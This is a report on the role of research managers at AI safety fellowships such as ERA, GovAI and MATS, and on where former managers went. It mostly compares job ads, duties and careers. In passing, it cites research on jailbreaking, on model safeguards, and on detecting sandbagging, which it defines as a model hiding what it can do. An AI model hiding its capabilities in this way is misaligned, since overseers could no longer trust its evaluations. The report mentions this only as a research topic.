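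The number of projects per manager has varied too. In its *AI Research Managers* advertisement, which closed in September 2025, ERA asked managers to "direct, shape, and oversee" up to 15 projects. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, an AI-written summary of an advertisement from April 2026, gives five to eight projects and about 5 to 20 hours a week. At the 2023 rates, 15 fellows would need 22 to 68 hours a week, so a manager with that many could not give each of them as much attention as some fellows got in 2023.

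### Managing people who leave after eight weeks

Räuker and Futerman took much of their general advice from a book on managing permanent staff, and they explain where a fellowship differs. An organisation wants to keep good researchers, so its managers have to think about whether those researchers will still be satisfied and learning in a year or two. A fellowship manager has only 8 to 12 weeks, so there is less time to support someone's overall growth. Managers at ERA also didn't need to fit the projects together, because ERA wanted to improve researchers and had no research agenda of its own.

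Both differences make the manager's job easier, but they also leave out things a research lead has to learn. A manager can help five fellows with five unrelated projects and never have to decide which of them deserves another year of funding. If a fellow is losing interest in week seven, the manager can let them finish and leave, whereas a team leader would have to find out why and perhaps change the person's work.

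### GovAI

GovAI's fellows spend three months working on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced AI. GovAI calls the fellows' mentors "supervisors". Fellows spend the first two weeks deciding what to work on, with advice from their mentor and research manager, and the remaining ten weeks doing the work.

GovAI's research managers look after more people than ERA's did in 2023. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a GovAI job advertisement that closed in September 2026, lists 10 to 15 fellows per cohort, all with weekly meetings. The figure for Washington is around ten, according to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*.

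All of these managers have "primary ownership" of making sure that fellows set clear goals and timelines and get support with their projects and job searches. The mentor has "primary responsibility" for feedback on the work. An earlier advertisement, GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, makes the manager "solely responsible" for research managing about 15 fellows, but it gives mentors the same responsibility for feedback. Managers also comment on research plans and results, so a fellow may get two opinions, and the wording suggests that the mentor's should count for more.

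GovAI's managers have more influence over who gets in. They grade applications, interview people and recommend candidates, in a programme that receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places. They also collect project ideas, recruit mentors and pair them with incoming fellows, so unlike MATS managers, they can affect both a fellow's choice of project and the advice the fellow gets on it. But they share these decisions with colleagues, and the fellow makes the final choice of topic.

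In February 2026 GovAI described research or research management experience as "a strong plus", and said managers might be able to spend some time on their own research between fellowships. In its September advertisement, GovAI still prefers research experience but doesn't mention time for research. That time could have helped someone who hoped to lead a team, because helping with other people's projects doesn't add to a manager's own publications.

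### Published outcomes

About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of the others were studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields. The 60% isn't comparable with the 75% to 80% that MATS reports, because GovAI counts alumni in other areas of AI safety as working in other fields. Alumni also estimated that their time at GovAI would increase their impact on AI governance by around 40%. GovAI gives no comparison group for the 60% or the 40%, and neither figure shows how many alumni lead a team or what their research manager contributed. GovAI has now built its first full database of alumni careers, which could at least show how many lead a team.

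ERA has published less. In 2023 it said it was evaluating its impact and might release the results, but no evaluation seems to be public. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page names the current employers of 27 of the more than 200 people ERA has supported, and quotes 12 fellows. Two of the 12 mention a research manager. Another, from 2024, says they "rapidly improved at identifying research questions that are both impactful and tractable". Identifying such questions is one of a research lead's main tasks, but the fellow credits "ERA's mentorship", which could mean the mentor, the manager or both.

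For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. He found that 20% of ERA's alumni had done another fellowship afterwards, compared with 10% of GovAI's and 7% of MATS's. ERA's alumni were also less likely than the others to have done one before. ERA therefore seems to take people at an earlier stage, so its alumni would probably take longer to lead a team even if its managers were excellent. Clay's data covers only people who listed their fellowships on LinkedIn.

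### Who decides whether a project is good enough?

In all three programmes several people influence a fellow's project, but the manager's share differs.

| Decision | ERA, 2023 | GovAI, 2026 | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a place | Managers interview applicants and help choose them | Managers grade, interview and recommend | Mentors rank applicants who pass MATS's tests |
| Who mentors the fellow | The manager helps find someone | Managers recruit and pair mentors | The matching process decides |
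| What the fellow studies | The fellow proposes, and the manager and mentor refine it | The fellow chooses, with advice from both | The mentor or the fellow, depending on the stream |
| Whether the research is good | Mainly the mentor, with comments from the manager | Mainly the mentor, with comments from the manager | The mentor, and independent reviewers for an extension |

MATS has the clearest test of quality, its decision on extensions, but research managers don't make that decision. An older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* said that MATS leadership usually deferred to the mentor.

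ERA's fellows had to submit an abstract after one week, present their progress in week five and hand in their work in week eight. Räuker and Futerman don't describe anyone failing a fellow at these points, or a manager with the power to stop a project. Managers had the most authority before the fellowship began, when they decided which fellows to admit and what to change in their proposals. Once the research was under way, they could question and advise fellows much as a MATS manager does.

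### What the extra authority teaches, and what it requires

Suppose an ERA manager admits someone after an impressive interview, persuades them to narrow their proposal and finds them a mentor, but by the presentation in week five the fellow has almost nothing to show. The manager now has to ask whether they misjudged the applicant, cut the wrong part of the project or chose a mentor who was too busy. A MATS manager might notice the problem just as early, but would learn less from it because they didn't make any of those choices. Research leads regularly have to hire people and define projects on limited evidence, then deal with the results.

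An ERA manager learns slowly, though, because four or five fellows a year provide few decisions to learn from, and the manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether many research questions were worth asking. GovAI's managers see 20 to 30 fellows a year across two cohorts, so they have more cases to compare, but their own decisions affect the outcomes less.

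The manager can also get practice that the fellow needed. A manager who rewrites a vague proposal before the fellowship starts gets better at defining projects, but the fellow may only learn to follow the new plan. GovAI's two weeks of exploration seem better for a fellow who wants to lead, provided the manager asks questions and lets the fellow choose. ERA's managers could do something similar by asking the fellow to find a proposal's weaknesses before they point them out.

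A manager's own research experience matters more when they have this much influence, because there may be nobody to correct a mistake in time. If a MATS manager gives bad advice about an experiment, the mentor can overrule it within days. An ERA manager could approve a poor question before the fellow had a mentor, and even if the mentor then saw the problem straight away, changing the question would use up part of an eight-week project. The manager also needs experience to find the right mentor, which requires knowing who works on the topic and who supervises beginners well.

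The job advertisements fit this pattern. ERA expects a strong background in AI safety and governance, while GovAI, where mentors are mainly responsible for feedback, treats research experience as optional. But the people best qualified for the ERA role can often lead research themselves, and AI safety organisations already find such people hard to hire.

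## Three months as a research manager before leading a team

In May 2026 a researcher argued on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, that working briefly as a research manager can speed up a research career. The proposal was for people who have done some technical research but haven't found a permanent job. They would take a contract as a research manager for about three months, instead of joining another fellowship as a junior researcher, and then go back to research.

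The author had managed six groups in the winter 2025–26 edition of the part-time programme MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students). By May the author was doing research in the PIBBSS Fellowship, which pairs people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors, and was thinking of becoming a research manager permanently.

The author compares managing five groups, each with one mentor and three or four juniors, with being a junior in one of them. The manager practises setting priorities, sharing out work, keeping up morale, scheduling and getting results published. The manager also sees how five mentors supervise, how five teams fare and what mistakes they make. The author thinks people learn much of this only by taking part in projects, and a researcher would need more than a year to take part in five.

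The manager can then write on a CV that they managed five teams, which produced, say, three papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The author thinks this would help them apply for senior research, team lead and management jobs, and for grants to start a group. The manager also gets to know five mentors from different organisations, who can write references, and 15 to 20 juniors, some of whom will soon work in the field.

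The author acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, since the post gives only the main points in favour of research and leaves out internships and independent work. A junior researcher gains technical experience, a deeper understanding of one area, possibly a first-author paper, and a mentor who may hire them. The author advises anyone without a first-author paper to get one before becoming a manager, and thinks managing makes most sense for people who would gain little from another paper. Managers also make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on unfinished projects, and can find the work emotionally draining.

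### How much a manager sees of five groups

The count of five projects in three months is correct, but MARS projects are small. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH)'s *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* describes a programme running from 1 December to early or mid-February, with one week in Cambridge and the rest remote. According to CAISH, participants in the early 2025 edition volunteered for about eight hours a week. At that rate, a team of three or four works 240 to 320 hours over ten weeks, while one MATS fellow works about 400. Five MARS teams therefore work about as many hours as three or four MATS fellows.

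A research manager sees only part of each team's work. CAISH's teams met their research managers weekly. If a meeting lasts an hour, the manager spends about ten hours with each team, while each participant spends about 80 on the project. Ten hours is probably enough to notice that one mentor gives clearer instructions than another, or that one team member does most of the work. It's less likely to be enough to learn why an experiment failed, unless the manager reads the code or the data between meetings.

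The author's list of what a manager practises does not include choosing a research direction. Setting priorities comes closest, but a manager can help a team decide which experiment to run next without asking whether the project is a good idea. MARS applicants who pass the first stage may have to apply separately to particular mentors, so the mentors have presumably settled much of the direction by the time a manager meets the team.

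The manager would see more of this decision at other fellowships. Many PIBBSS fellows arrive without a fixed project and develop one with their mentor. Principles of Intelligence, which runs the fellowship, wants its research manager to be able to nurture half-formed ideas, criticise them strongly and judge when to do each. A manager there could watch about two dozen fellows look for a research question and argue with them about it.

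In either programme, the contract ends before anyone knows which research questions were good. ICML usually announces its decisions around the start of May, so a manager who finished in February would wait more than two months to learn whether a project's paper was accepted. Finding out whether other researchers use the results takes longer. A manager could follow the projects afterwards, but only in their own time.

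How much practice a manager gets in running a team also depends on the programme. For a typical list of duties, the author refers readers to a guide to research management from Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London. According to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (2026), Pivotal's managers give each of about 25 fellows weekly help with scoping, obstacles and career planning. But each fellow has a project with an outside mentor, as at MATS, so the managers have few teams whose work they could divide up. MARS offers better practice at this. Its participants are also volunteers with other commitments, so managers soon learn whether they can keep people working without any power to make them.

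### What employers ask of research leads

The author's claim about CVs has some support from FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research institute in Berkeley. In its *Research Lead* advertisement, posted in April 2026, FAR.AI asks for leadership experience, which can include running a team, supervising graduate students or helping new researchers in a fellowship. FAR.AI also says it cares more about experience than job titles. A three-month contract as a research manager would seem to count.

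It would meet only one of FAR.AI's requirements, though. Applicants also need a strong research record, a clear view of which safety research will matter most over the next few years, and either a research agenda or an area they could turn into one within months. They send a statement of research direction and two or three pieces of work, and explain what they personally contributed to each. Having managed the team would be a weak contribution to list. Applicants later give a talk to FAR.AI's researchers and do a five-day paid work trial.

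The contract could still help a researcher who has good papers and a promising agenda but no experience of helping junior researchers. FAR.AI suggests that people without enough leadership experience apply to be research scientists and work on somebody else's agenda. After three months as a manager, this researcher might qualify for the lead post instead.

Requirements elsewhere vary a lot. The table includes the team-leading posts at the Center for AI Safety and in biological safety at Anthropic. It adds two other lead posts, Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead* and Palisade Research's *Research Lead*, and a May 2025 advertisement for a manager of alignment researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.

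| Employer | Experience with people | Research or technical experience |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Has led a team, mentored students or supported fellows | Strong record, plus an agenda or an area to develop |
| Rethink Priorities | Has managed or mentored, or is clearly ready to manage | Has done or overseen strategic research on AI |
| Center for AI Safety | Can grow into the role | Research ability matters most |
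| Palisade Research | Has succeeded in leading engineering or research teams | At least six years of technical work; can spot valuable directions |
| AI Security Institute | Has managed strong research or engineering teams | Hands-on work with language models; strong academic record |
| Anthropic | Has managed a technical team, including hiring and performance; three years or more preferred | Has set a team's technical direction; knows modern biology |

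Three months as a research manager would help an applicant most at FAR.AI and Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities also accepts people who are clearly ready to manage, so some applicants might not need the three months. An applicant to the Center for AI Safety might do better to spend the time on a strong paper. Palisade wants six years of technical experience, and three months is about 4% of that. At Anthropic, the manager hires people, reviews their performance and decides what the team builds, while most fellowship managers do none of these things.

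The job title could also mislead employers. In *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) used "Research Manager" to mean someone who leads a four-person team and sets its strategy. An applicant who had spent three months as a research manager in a fellowship would need to explain the difference or risk seeming to claim more than they had done.

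Advertisements show what employers ask for but not whom they hire. No employer seems to have reported whether applicants with this experience do better than similar applicants without it.

### Five mentors or one

Employers told MATS that they trusted references from researchers who had worked with the candidate, and the Center for AI Safety lists earlier collaboration with its director or team as an advantage. Knowing five mentors would help a research manager less than it seems, because the mentors would mostly have seen the manager keep projects on schedule and deal with people, and could say little about the manager's own research. A mentor who had supervised someone's project for three months could say a lot about that person's research, and might offer them a job.

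For a team lead post, one detailed reference about someone's research is probably worth more than five that praise how organised they are. Once an applicant has that reference, another mentor saying that they do good experiments may add little. FAR.AI calls referees before it decides, and it might want to hear from someone who has seen the applicant help a struggling team.

The juniors may be the more useful contacts for a manager who does become a lead. New leads have to hire, and MATS's interviewees complained that a short fellowship project often doesn't show whether someone can work independently. A former manager would have seen 15 to 20 possible recruits at work and would know which of them needed constant help. The author presents the juniors mainly as people who could introduce the manager to employers, and doesn't mention that the manager might later want to hire them.

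### Getting such a contract

Fellowships offer temporary research manager posts, although three months is on the short side. Principles of Intelligence advertised for a manager to support about 24 fellows at the PIBBSS Fellowship in Cape Town in winter 2026–27. The job is full-time during the fellowship and part-time before and after it, adding up to 4.5 to 5 months of full-time work. It pays $6,000 to $9,000 a month, or $27,000 to $45,000 in total, plus accommodation. Even the lower rate is close to a MATS fellow's stipend, so a researcher needn't lose much money by choosing to manage.

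Other contracts pay less but leave more time for research. In October 2025 Apart Research, which supports AI safety research teams around the world, sought a part-time contractor to guide teams towards publication. The contractor would run kick-off meetings and comment on proposals and drafts, much like a manager at MARS. At 20 to 30 hours a week and $20 to $35 an hour, the pay comes to roughly $1,700 to $4,500 a month. A contractor working 40 hours a week in total would have 10 to 20 hours left for their own research, which might be enough to keep a project going. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an AI-written summary of an April 2026 advertisement, describes a part-time, fixed-term post in London with 8 to 14 fellows. The post is meant for early-career researchers as well as people from operations.

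The people the author has in mind might find it hard to get the better-paid jobs. Principles of Intelligence requires experience of supporting researchers day to day, even if this wasn't the applicant's formal role, so a researcher who has only worked on their own projects would not qualify. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's announcement, *CBAI is hiring research managers*, suggests that the work could suit people from research coordination, teaching or programme management, who may know less about AI safety than such a researcher but more about helping people.

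Principles of Intelligence also treats its contract as a trial for a permanent job. Under the proposal, most people are expected to return to research, though it would be welcome if a few stayed. An employer may prefer that most stay, because it has to recruit and train each manager, and if that person leaves after one cohort, the next fellows get another beginner. *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* describes a similar difficulty. Organisations can't practically vet freelancers as carefully as permanent staff, even though poor work can still do a lot of damage. A bad research manager might affect the only fellowship a fellow ever does.

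This weakens the author's argument from impact. The author cites Kidd's view that research managers are a bottleneck, and infers that someone would probably do more good as a manager than as one more fellow, depending on how easily the programme could replace them. But 80,000 Hours attributed the shortage partly to the job's need for management experience. A researcher on a first contract brings mainly knowledge of AI safety, and leaves just as they have gained some of that experience. The argument is stronger if the programme would otherwise have no manager at all, or if the researcher comes back for later cohorts.

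### Research management as a career of its own

Asked how the job prepares people for future roles, the MATS manager who prefers to be called a research coach replied that it is a great medium- or long-term career in itself. There is always more to learn, and managers see some of the most interesting research in the field as it happens. The coach likes learning about many subjects without spending months on one small question, which a research lead more or less has to be willing to do.

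On this view, the proposal appeals to the wrong people, because the coach cares more about whether managers enjoy helping others than about whether they want to do research. A researcher who takes the job for the CV may still be good at it, but they have to be willing to give up an hour saved for their own paper when a fellow needs extra time to talk about a quarrel with a collaborator. Someone who resents that every week would be a poor manager, though they might learn something useful about how they would behave as head of a team.

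People who stay longer also become eligible for jobs they couldn't prepare for in three months. GovAI offers some promising applicants an associate post before they become full research managers, and has planned to appoint a head for its UK fellowships. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* role is for people with at least four years in programme management or similar work, and may include running fellowships. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering (Research)* manages the people who lead its research groups and earns up to $350,000 a year, compared with $270,000 for the research leads. FAR.AI asks for at least three years of managing technical teams and warns that the job is a poor fit for anyone who wants to lead a research direction.

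Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* follows the same pattern, and the research lead is a separate post. Anthropic had no vacancy for a manager on that team, but it described someone with at least two to five years of experience leading highly technical teams. It is unclear whether years spent with fellows would count. A long career in research management could therefore lead to a senior job but never to the one the LessWrong author wants.

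The coach also doubts that planning a career several years ahead makes sense while AI is changing work so quickly, or at least thinks it is very hard to do well. This counts against taking any job mainly for what it might lead to. A researcher who expects AI to take over most research soon might do as much of their own research as possible now. Another might expect AI to learn to run experiments before it learns to settle disputes between colleagues, and so prefer to practise settling disputes. 80,000 Hours leans towards the second view, and expects the field to need more experienced managers who can check AI's work and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. But it has mid-career professionals in mind, not people who have completed only one contract.

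Better AI might also make it easier to move from management to research. The coach thinks coding agents can almost take over the parts of research they find unpleasant, such as software engineering, and the coach might one day do research with them. If agents took over that work, managers would have less need of the technical practice they missed, provided they had learned to recognise a good question and not only to keep projects on schedule.

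Researchers can test whether they like managing without giving up three months. The coach mainly recommends mentoring part-time in Algoverse's AI Research Program, where mentors manage people and projects and give feedback on ideas and conference papers, while other staff provide the technical expertise. Algoverse trains its mentors and checks on them weekly. The coach's other experience before joining MATS included managing an intern and leading a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme.

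Leading a project at AI Safety Camp may suit a future research lead better than a research manager's contract. Project leads there propose their own research and choose their own teams, so they have to persuade other people to work on their question and deal with the consequences if it is a bad one. They can usually continue their other research at the same time. They don't get to compare five mentors, though, and a researcher who has only ever had one supervisor may not realise how much they are copying that person's way of running a team.

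## Where former research managers work

If a few months as a research manager help people lead research, some who held the job longer should be leading research by now. Ten former managers from MATS and ERA have later jobs that are public and clear enough to classify. Five went on to run programmes or staff teams, two lead research, two manage research for another organisation, and one took a technical post.

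### Ten careers

The table sorts people by the latest job whose duties are public. For Henry Sleight and Daniel Filan, that isn't the job they have now. The rules are:

- **Research lead:** directs a research organisation, or leads research according to their employer.
- **Researcher:** does research or technical assessment, with no stated leading role.
- **Research manager elsewhere:** supports researchers at a different organisation.
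- **Programme lead:** runs a programme or staff team, or is a chief of staff.
- **Other:** anything else, although none of the ten needed this category.

| Former manager | Fellowship | Latest job with public details | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Tice | ERA | Co-director of Geodesic Research | Research lead |
| Fazl Barez | ERA | Senior postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, leading research initiatives | Research lead |
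| Daniel Filan | MATS | Technical staff at METR, until the first half of 2026 | Researcher |
| Cameron Holmes | MATS | Research management at the AI Security Institute | Research manager elsewhere |
| Morgan Simpson | ERA | Research programme manager at Constellation | Research manager elsewhere |
| Henry Sleight | MATS | Manager of the Anthropic Fellows Program, until some time after August 2025 | Programme lead |
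| Cory | MATS | Chief of staff at MATS | Programme lead |
| Nate Delaney-Busch | MATS | Interim scientific director at MATS | Programme lead |
| Keivan Navaie | MATS | Residency lead at MATS | Programme lead |
| Moritz von Knebel | ERA | Chief of staff at LawAI | Programme lead |

Four other people have no confirmed current job. ML Anthology's *Räuker, Tilman* page lists two workshop papers by Tilman Räuker, formerly of ERA, the later one from 2025, but no employer. Shujaat Mirza has described supporting fellows at MATS "as an Amplifier" without giving a job title, and so may not have been a research manager. The other two are Avery Griffin and Ryan Carey, both formerly at MATS.

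The tally also excludes 15 former ERA managers whose later careers have not been checked. Fourteen are among the 18 previous research managers ERA lists. The other is Hanna Pálya, who isn't on that list but, according to nandini, managed biosecurity fellows in 2023. Some of the 15 may well be leading research.

### Henry Sleight

Sleight is the best documented of the ten and the hardest to classify. He studied classics at Oxford and co-founded the Global Challenges Project before he worked on AI safety. On his personal page, he describes leading a 30-person research programme for MATS in London, where one team wrote a paper on debate between language models that won a best paper award at ICML. He also ran the 2023 trial for Ethan Perez's fellows, so he was already running a programme when he did the work that became research management.

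According to Constellation, he was also a fellow in its Astra Fellowship, where Perez supervised his research on model collapse (the decline in quality when models train on other models' output), introspection, and ways to break or defend a model's safeguards.

Sleight's publication list leaves unclear how much of this research he led. His ML Anthology page (*Sleight, Henry*) lists 17 publications, but only 11 are distinct papers, because several are workshop versions of the same work. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has usually supervised it. Sleight is neither first nor last author on any of the 11. He is eighth of 11 authors on a paper about jailbreaking and second of three on *All Code, No Thought* (2026), where he presumably did a larger share. A middle author may have done anything from running important experiments to keeping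 the project on schedule. The page also omits some of his work, including a paper on "persona vectors" that he names among the work he is proudest of.

Perez co-authored nine of the 11 papers. The LessWrong proposal recommends research management partly because it introduces people to several mentors, but Sleight seems to have published mostly through a long association with one.

By August 2025 he was managing the Anthropic Fellows Program at Constellation and wrote that he was "supervising 15+ concurrent projects". If he spent a 40-hour week only on supervision, he could give each project at most two hours and 40 minutes. That is more than the hour and a half Holmes gave each fellow at MATS, though a project can have several fellows.

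He probably didn't choose the topics of most of those projects. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who choose a project and shape it with the mentor. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. These results reflect well on whoever ran the programme, but they don't show who came up with the research ideas.

Sleight led a programme and contributed to research as a co-author. If one of the 15 projects he followed had produced a false result, people would have asked the fellow and the mentor to explain it. There is still a case for calling his role research leadership, because someone who follows 15 projects can move a collaborator or some computing from one to another, and may influence more research this way than the head of a four-person team. His interest in the work also clearly went beyond schedules, since he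 took part in a recorded conversation with Perez and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research about how to develop project ideas from scratch.

Sleight's career is better evidence that research management can get someone into research at all. Sleight, a classics graduate, wrote in *Hiring* (2025) that this kind of role had "helped me break into AI safety research". He was trying to attract applicants when he wrote this, but his publications support the claim.

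He no longer seems to run the Anthropic programme. In November 2026, Constellation listed him under "Special Projects" without describing the post, and named Connor Smith and Peter Wallich as co-leads of the team that supports fellows.

### Constellation's research managers

Constellation calls the job "research program manager". Seven people hold it, three of them in senior posts, and they support three fellowships: Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. As at MATS, mentors supervise the research. Anthropic's fellows stay for four months and each get about $15,000 a month for computing, roughly three and a half times what MATS budgeted per fellow in early 2026.

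The job includes designing fellowships as well as helping the people in them. Wallich, for example, builds programmes to grow the field and also provides research management to fellows, according to MIT's *Peter Wallich* profile. In a 2025 recruitment notice, Sleight asked for "experienced operators" who had supported technical research or engineering teams, but did not ask that they had done research themselves.

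Most of the people Constellation hired had senior experience from other fields. Smith led engineering teams at software start-ups. Another manager spent seven years at Tesla and was a chief of staff when they left, and a third led organisations working to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Wallich was a senior risk adviser at the AI Security Institute. If any of them later leads a large team, that will be only weak evidence that Constellation taught them how.

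Simpson is the exception, because he has made a career of research management. He managed AI governance fellows at ERA in 2024, became a senior research manager at Pivotal, and now leads the design of research management across the programmes Constellation supports. He held two research fellowships before ERA and has co-authored papers since, so he could presumably have looked for a research post. His career fits the MATS research coach's view of the job as a profession in its own right, with a career ladder that spans several organisations.

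### People who left MATS

Daniel Filan, a former research manager, has worked at METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. METR's *Daniel Filan* page listed him in February 2026 as a member of technical staff working on risk assessment. By June METR listed him as a former employee, and his next post doesn't appear to be public.

His qualifications for assessing risks probably came from outside MATS. He finished a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2024 and has long run a podcast in which he interviews researchers about catastrophic risks from AI. He had decided against a research career before he joined MATS, and took the management job because he liked being around researchers and talking about their work. The job may have kept him close enough to research to move back towards it, which would matter to someone with a doctorate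 who isn't sure about leaving research for good.

Holmes stayed in research management. In *About my Job*, he called leaving MATS one of the toughest choices he had ever made and said he was excited to continue the same kind of work at the AI Security Institute. He doesn't give his title or describe his duties there. The institute has advertised for people to manage permanent teams of alignment researchers, so he may have far more authority than he had over fellows, or he may have much the same job with different researchers. The table lists him with research managers because he described the move that way.

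Griffin may have gone further into research than either of them. Griffin was a fellow and then a research manager at MATS, and has since left. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) lists an Avery Griffin at Anthropic as second author, after a first author from MATS. This is quite likely the same person, but nothing public confirms it. Even if it is, an author list can't show whether Griffin leads anything at Anthropic.

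### Promotion within MATS

Three of the five programme leads are still at MATS. Their promotions are easy to confirm, but all three held substantial posts before they became research managers.

MATS's chief of staff, Cory, spent a decade at Uber building and leading science and research teams that worked on policy, algorithmic fairness and marketing measurement. She already knew how to manage researchers before she worked with fellows, though MATS may have taught her about AI safety and the organisation she now helps to run.

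Keivan Navaie is a professor of AI at Lancaster University and a former principal technology adviser to the UK's data protection regulator. MATS's *Keivan Navaie* page still listed him as a research manager in April 2026. By November he had served as a senior research manager and then moved on to lead the MATS Residency, where he may help experienced researchers become research leads.

Nate Delaney-Busch, the interim scientific director, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and drove research programmes at start-ups working on rare epilepsies and other conditions. He was still a research manager in May 2026, according to MATS's *Nate Delaney-Busch* page. His new post sounds the closest of the three to leading research, but MATS doesn't describe its duties. A scientific director might decide which fields MATS supports, and so affect more research than most team leads do. Mentors and fellows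 would still choose the individual projects and be responsible for them.

Delaney-Busch and Navaie both moved up very quickly, within about seven months. MATS was growing fast and needed senior staff, and it already knew how these two worked. A research manager at a fellowship of stable size might wait years for a similar opening. Delaney-Busch's promotion may be temporary, since the new title includes the word "interim".

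The table doesn't include Matthew, MATS's interim head of growth, because MATS doesn't describe him as a former research manager. He worked in project management at the trading firm Jane Street before becoming MATS's second employee in the UK, where he built a small team into an established office. The table also leaves out Henning Bartsch because he is still a research manager, although MATS's *Henning Bartsch* page gives his title as "Extension Lead".

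### Former ERA managers

Tice is the clearest case of a fellowship research manager who went on to lead research. In July 2025 he and Puria Radmard founded Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge that studies how the data used early in a model's training affects its later behaviour. Before founding it, they had won about $335,000 in project grants from Open Philanthropy and the AI Security Institute. Their proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants, asked for $450,000 to cover six months. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the organisation presented its own research agenda and advertised for technical staff.

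Tice therefore has to raise money, recruit people and defend a research direction, which is most of what a research lead does. He shares the choice of direction, though. According to the proposal, another researcher, Kyle O'Brien, leads the main research agenda, and Radmard led Geodesic's early work on steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary text.

On ERA's *Careers* page, Tice credits the management job with letting him "move from targeting fellowships to full-time roles within AI Safety", and says he learned how to get a variety of stalled projects moving again. This is the best support so far for the LessWrong author's claim that managing can take the place of another junior fellowship. But ERA published the quotation to attract staff, and Tice doesn't say that he learned to choose a research question. He was also lead author of a paper on detecting sandbagging (when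 a model hides what it can do), so he had research of his own to show funders.

The job may also have helped Tice hire. O'Brien joined Geodesic through the ERA fellowship. It isn't public whether Tice managed him there, but a founder who had worked at ERA would have had an unusually good chance to learn which fellows could work independently.

Barez is also a research lead, but he probably would have reached his present post without ERA. He is a senior postdoctoral fellow who leads research initiatives in AI safety and interpretability, according to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Fazl Barez* page. When he managed fellows in 2024, he was already a research fellow in another Oxford group and had links with two research groups at Cambridge, according to ERA.

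Von Knebel went into programme leadership instead. LawAI's *Moritz von Knebel* page describes a research scholar who became chief of staff at LawAI, which works on law and AI. Von Knebel had already helped to run an organisation in 2023, as ERA's associate director as well as its research manager for AI governance. The LawAI biography mentions research posts in several countries but omits ERA, perhaps because the job was part-time and three years ago. A search of biographies for former research managers would therefore have missed von Knebel.

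Both research leads came from ERA, perhaps because its managers had extra authority over fellows and proposals. Another possible reason is that people like Barez could keep doing research in ERA's part-time posts, while full-time managers at MATS have little chance to build a research record. The difference in outcomes could also be chance, since there were only two research leads.

### Research leads who became managers

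People also move from leading research into managing fellows. At least four of MATS's current research managers had directed research before they joined:

- One led research at the start-up Leap Laboratories as its chief science officer.
- One was a principal investigator on NASA's AI work, after a postdoctoral post there.
- Patryk Wielopolski spent six years at the software company DataWalk, where he built its AI research agenda and led a team of research engineers.
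- One was a research lead at AI Safety Camp and twice did research at MATS. She also founded Athena, a mentorship programme for women in AI safety research.

Another manager led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, so he is closer to a former programme lead. Ryan Carey belongs with the researchers because he studied causal models in AI safety at Oxford. He had also founded the Effective Altruism Forum before MATS's *Ryan Carey* page listed him as a research manager in July 2026. By November he no longer appeared among the staff.

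This movement is partly deliberate, since MATS invites applications from experienced researchers and "experienced team managers". As a result, fellows get better-informed help, which mentors asked for in MATS's early survey, but the field may lose some research. A former chief science officer who supports a dozen fellows a year could still contribute more this way than by leading one small team, but nobody has tried to compare the two.

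If the NASA investigator becomes a research lead at an AI safety organisation in 2028, her biography will include her time as a research manager at MATS. A reader could easily conclude that this job prepared her to lead, even though she had led research before she took it.

A manager's job inside a research organisation may offer a more direct route to leading a team. Lisa Thiergart joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, as research manager in summer 2023. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart* page, Thiergart founded the institute's technical governance team in February 2024 and led its research. Thiergart had also done research as a MATS fellow, and helped pioneer a technique for steering a model by changing its internal activity. A similar promotion at MATS or ERA would be difficult even for someone just as able, because a fellowship has no permanent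 research teams for a manager to take over.

### How far ten careers can be trusted

Neither MATS nor ERA publishes a full list of former managers with their current jobs. ERA's list comes closest, but it gives only names and omits Simpson and Pálya. Of the 18 people on it, two are known to lead research and one, von Knebel, is known to do something else. The share who lead research could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 94%, depending on what the other 15 do.

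The ten are also not a fair sample. Founders describe their careers in funding proposals, and organisations publish biographies of their senior staff. A former manager who left AI safety, or who spent a year looking for work, is much harder to find. Three of the ten are easy to find only because they never left MATS. Programme leads are therefore probably over-represented, and people whose careers did not advance after the job may be missing completely.

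Public information about where former research managers work goes out of date quickly. Filan, a former manager, was listed on METR's technical staff in February 2026 but was no longer on it by June. Sleight's own page still listed him as managing the Anthropic programme after Constellation had moved him to other work. ERA's recruitment page still lists Tice as a research manager, although ERA lists him elsewhere as a former one.

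Given those limits, fellowship management seems to lead fairly easily to more management. Five of the ten run programmes or staff teams, and two more support researchers elsewhere. The three who reached research or technical posts each had other research credentials: Filan had a doctorate in the subject, Barez already had a research post at Oxford, and Tice was the lead author of a paper. No one in the table is known to have become a research lead through the management job alone.
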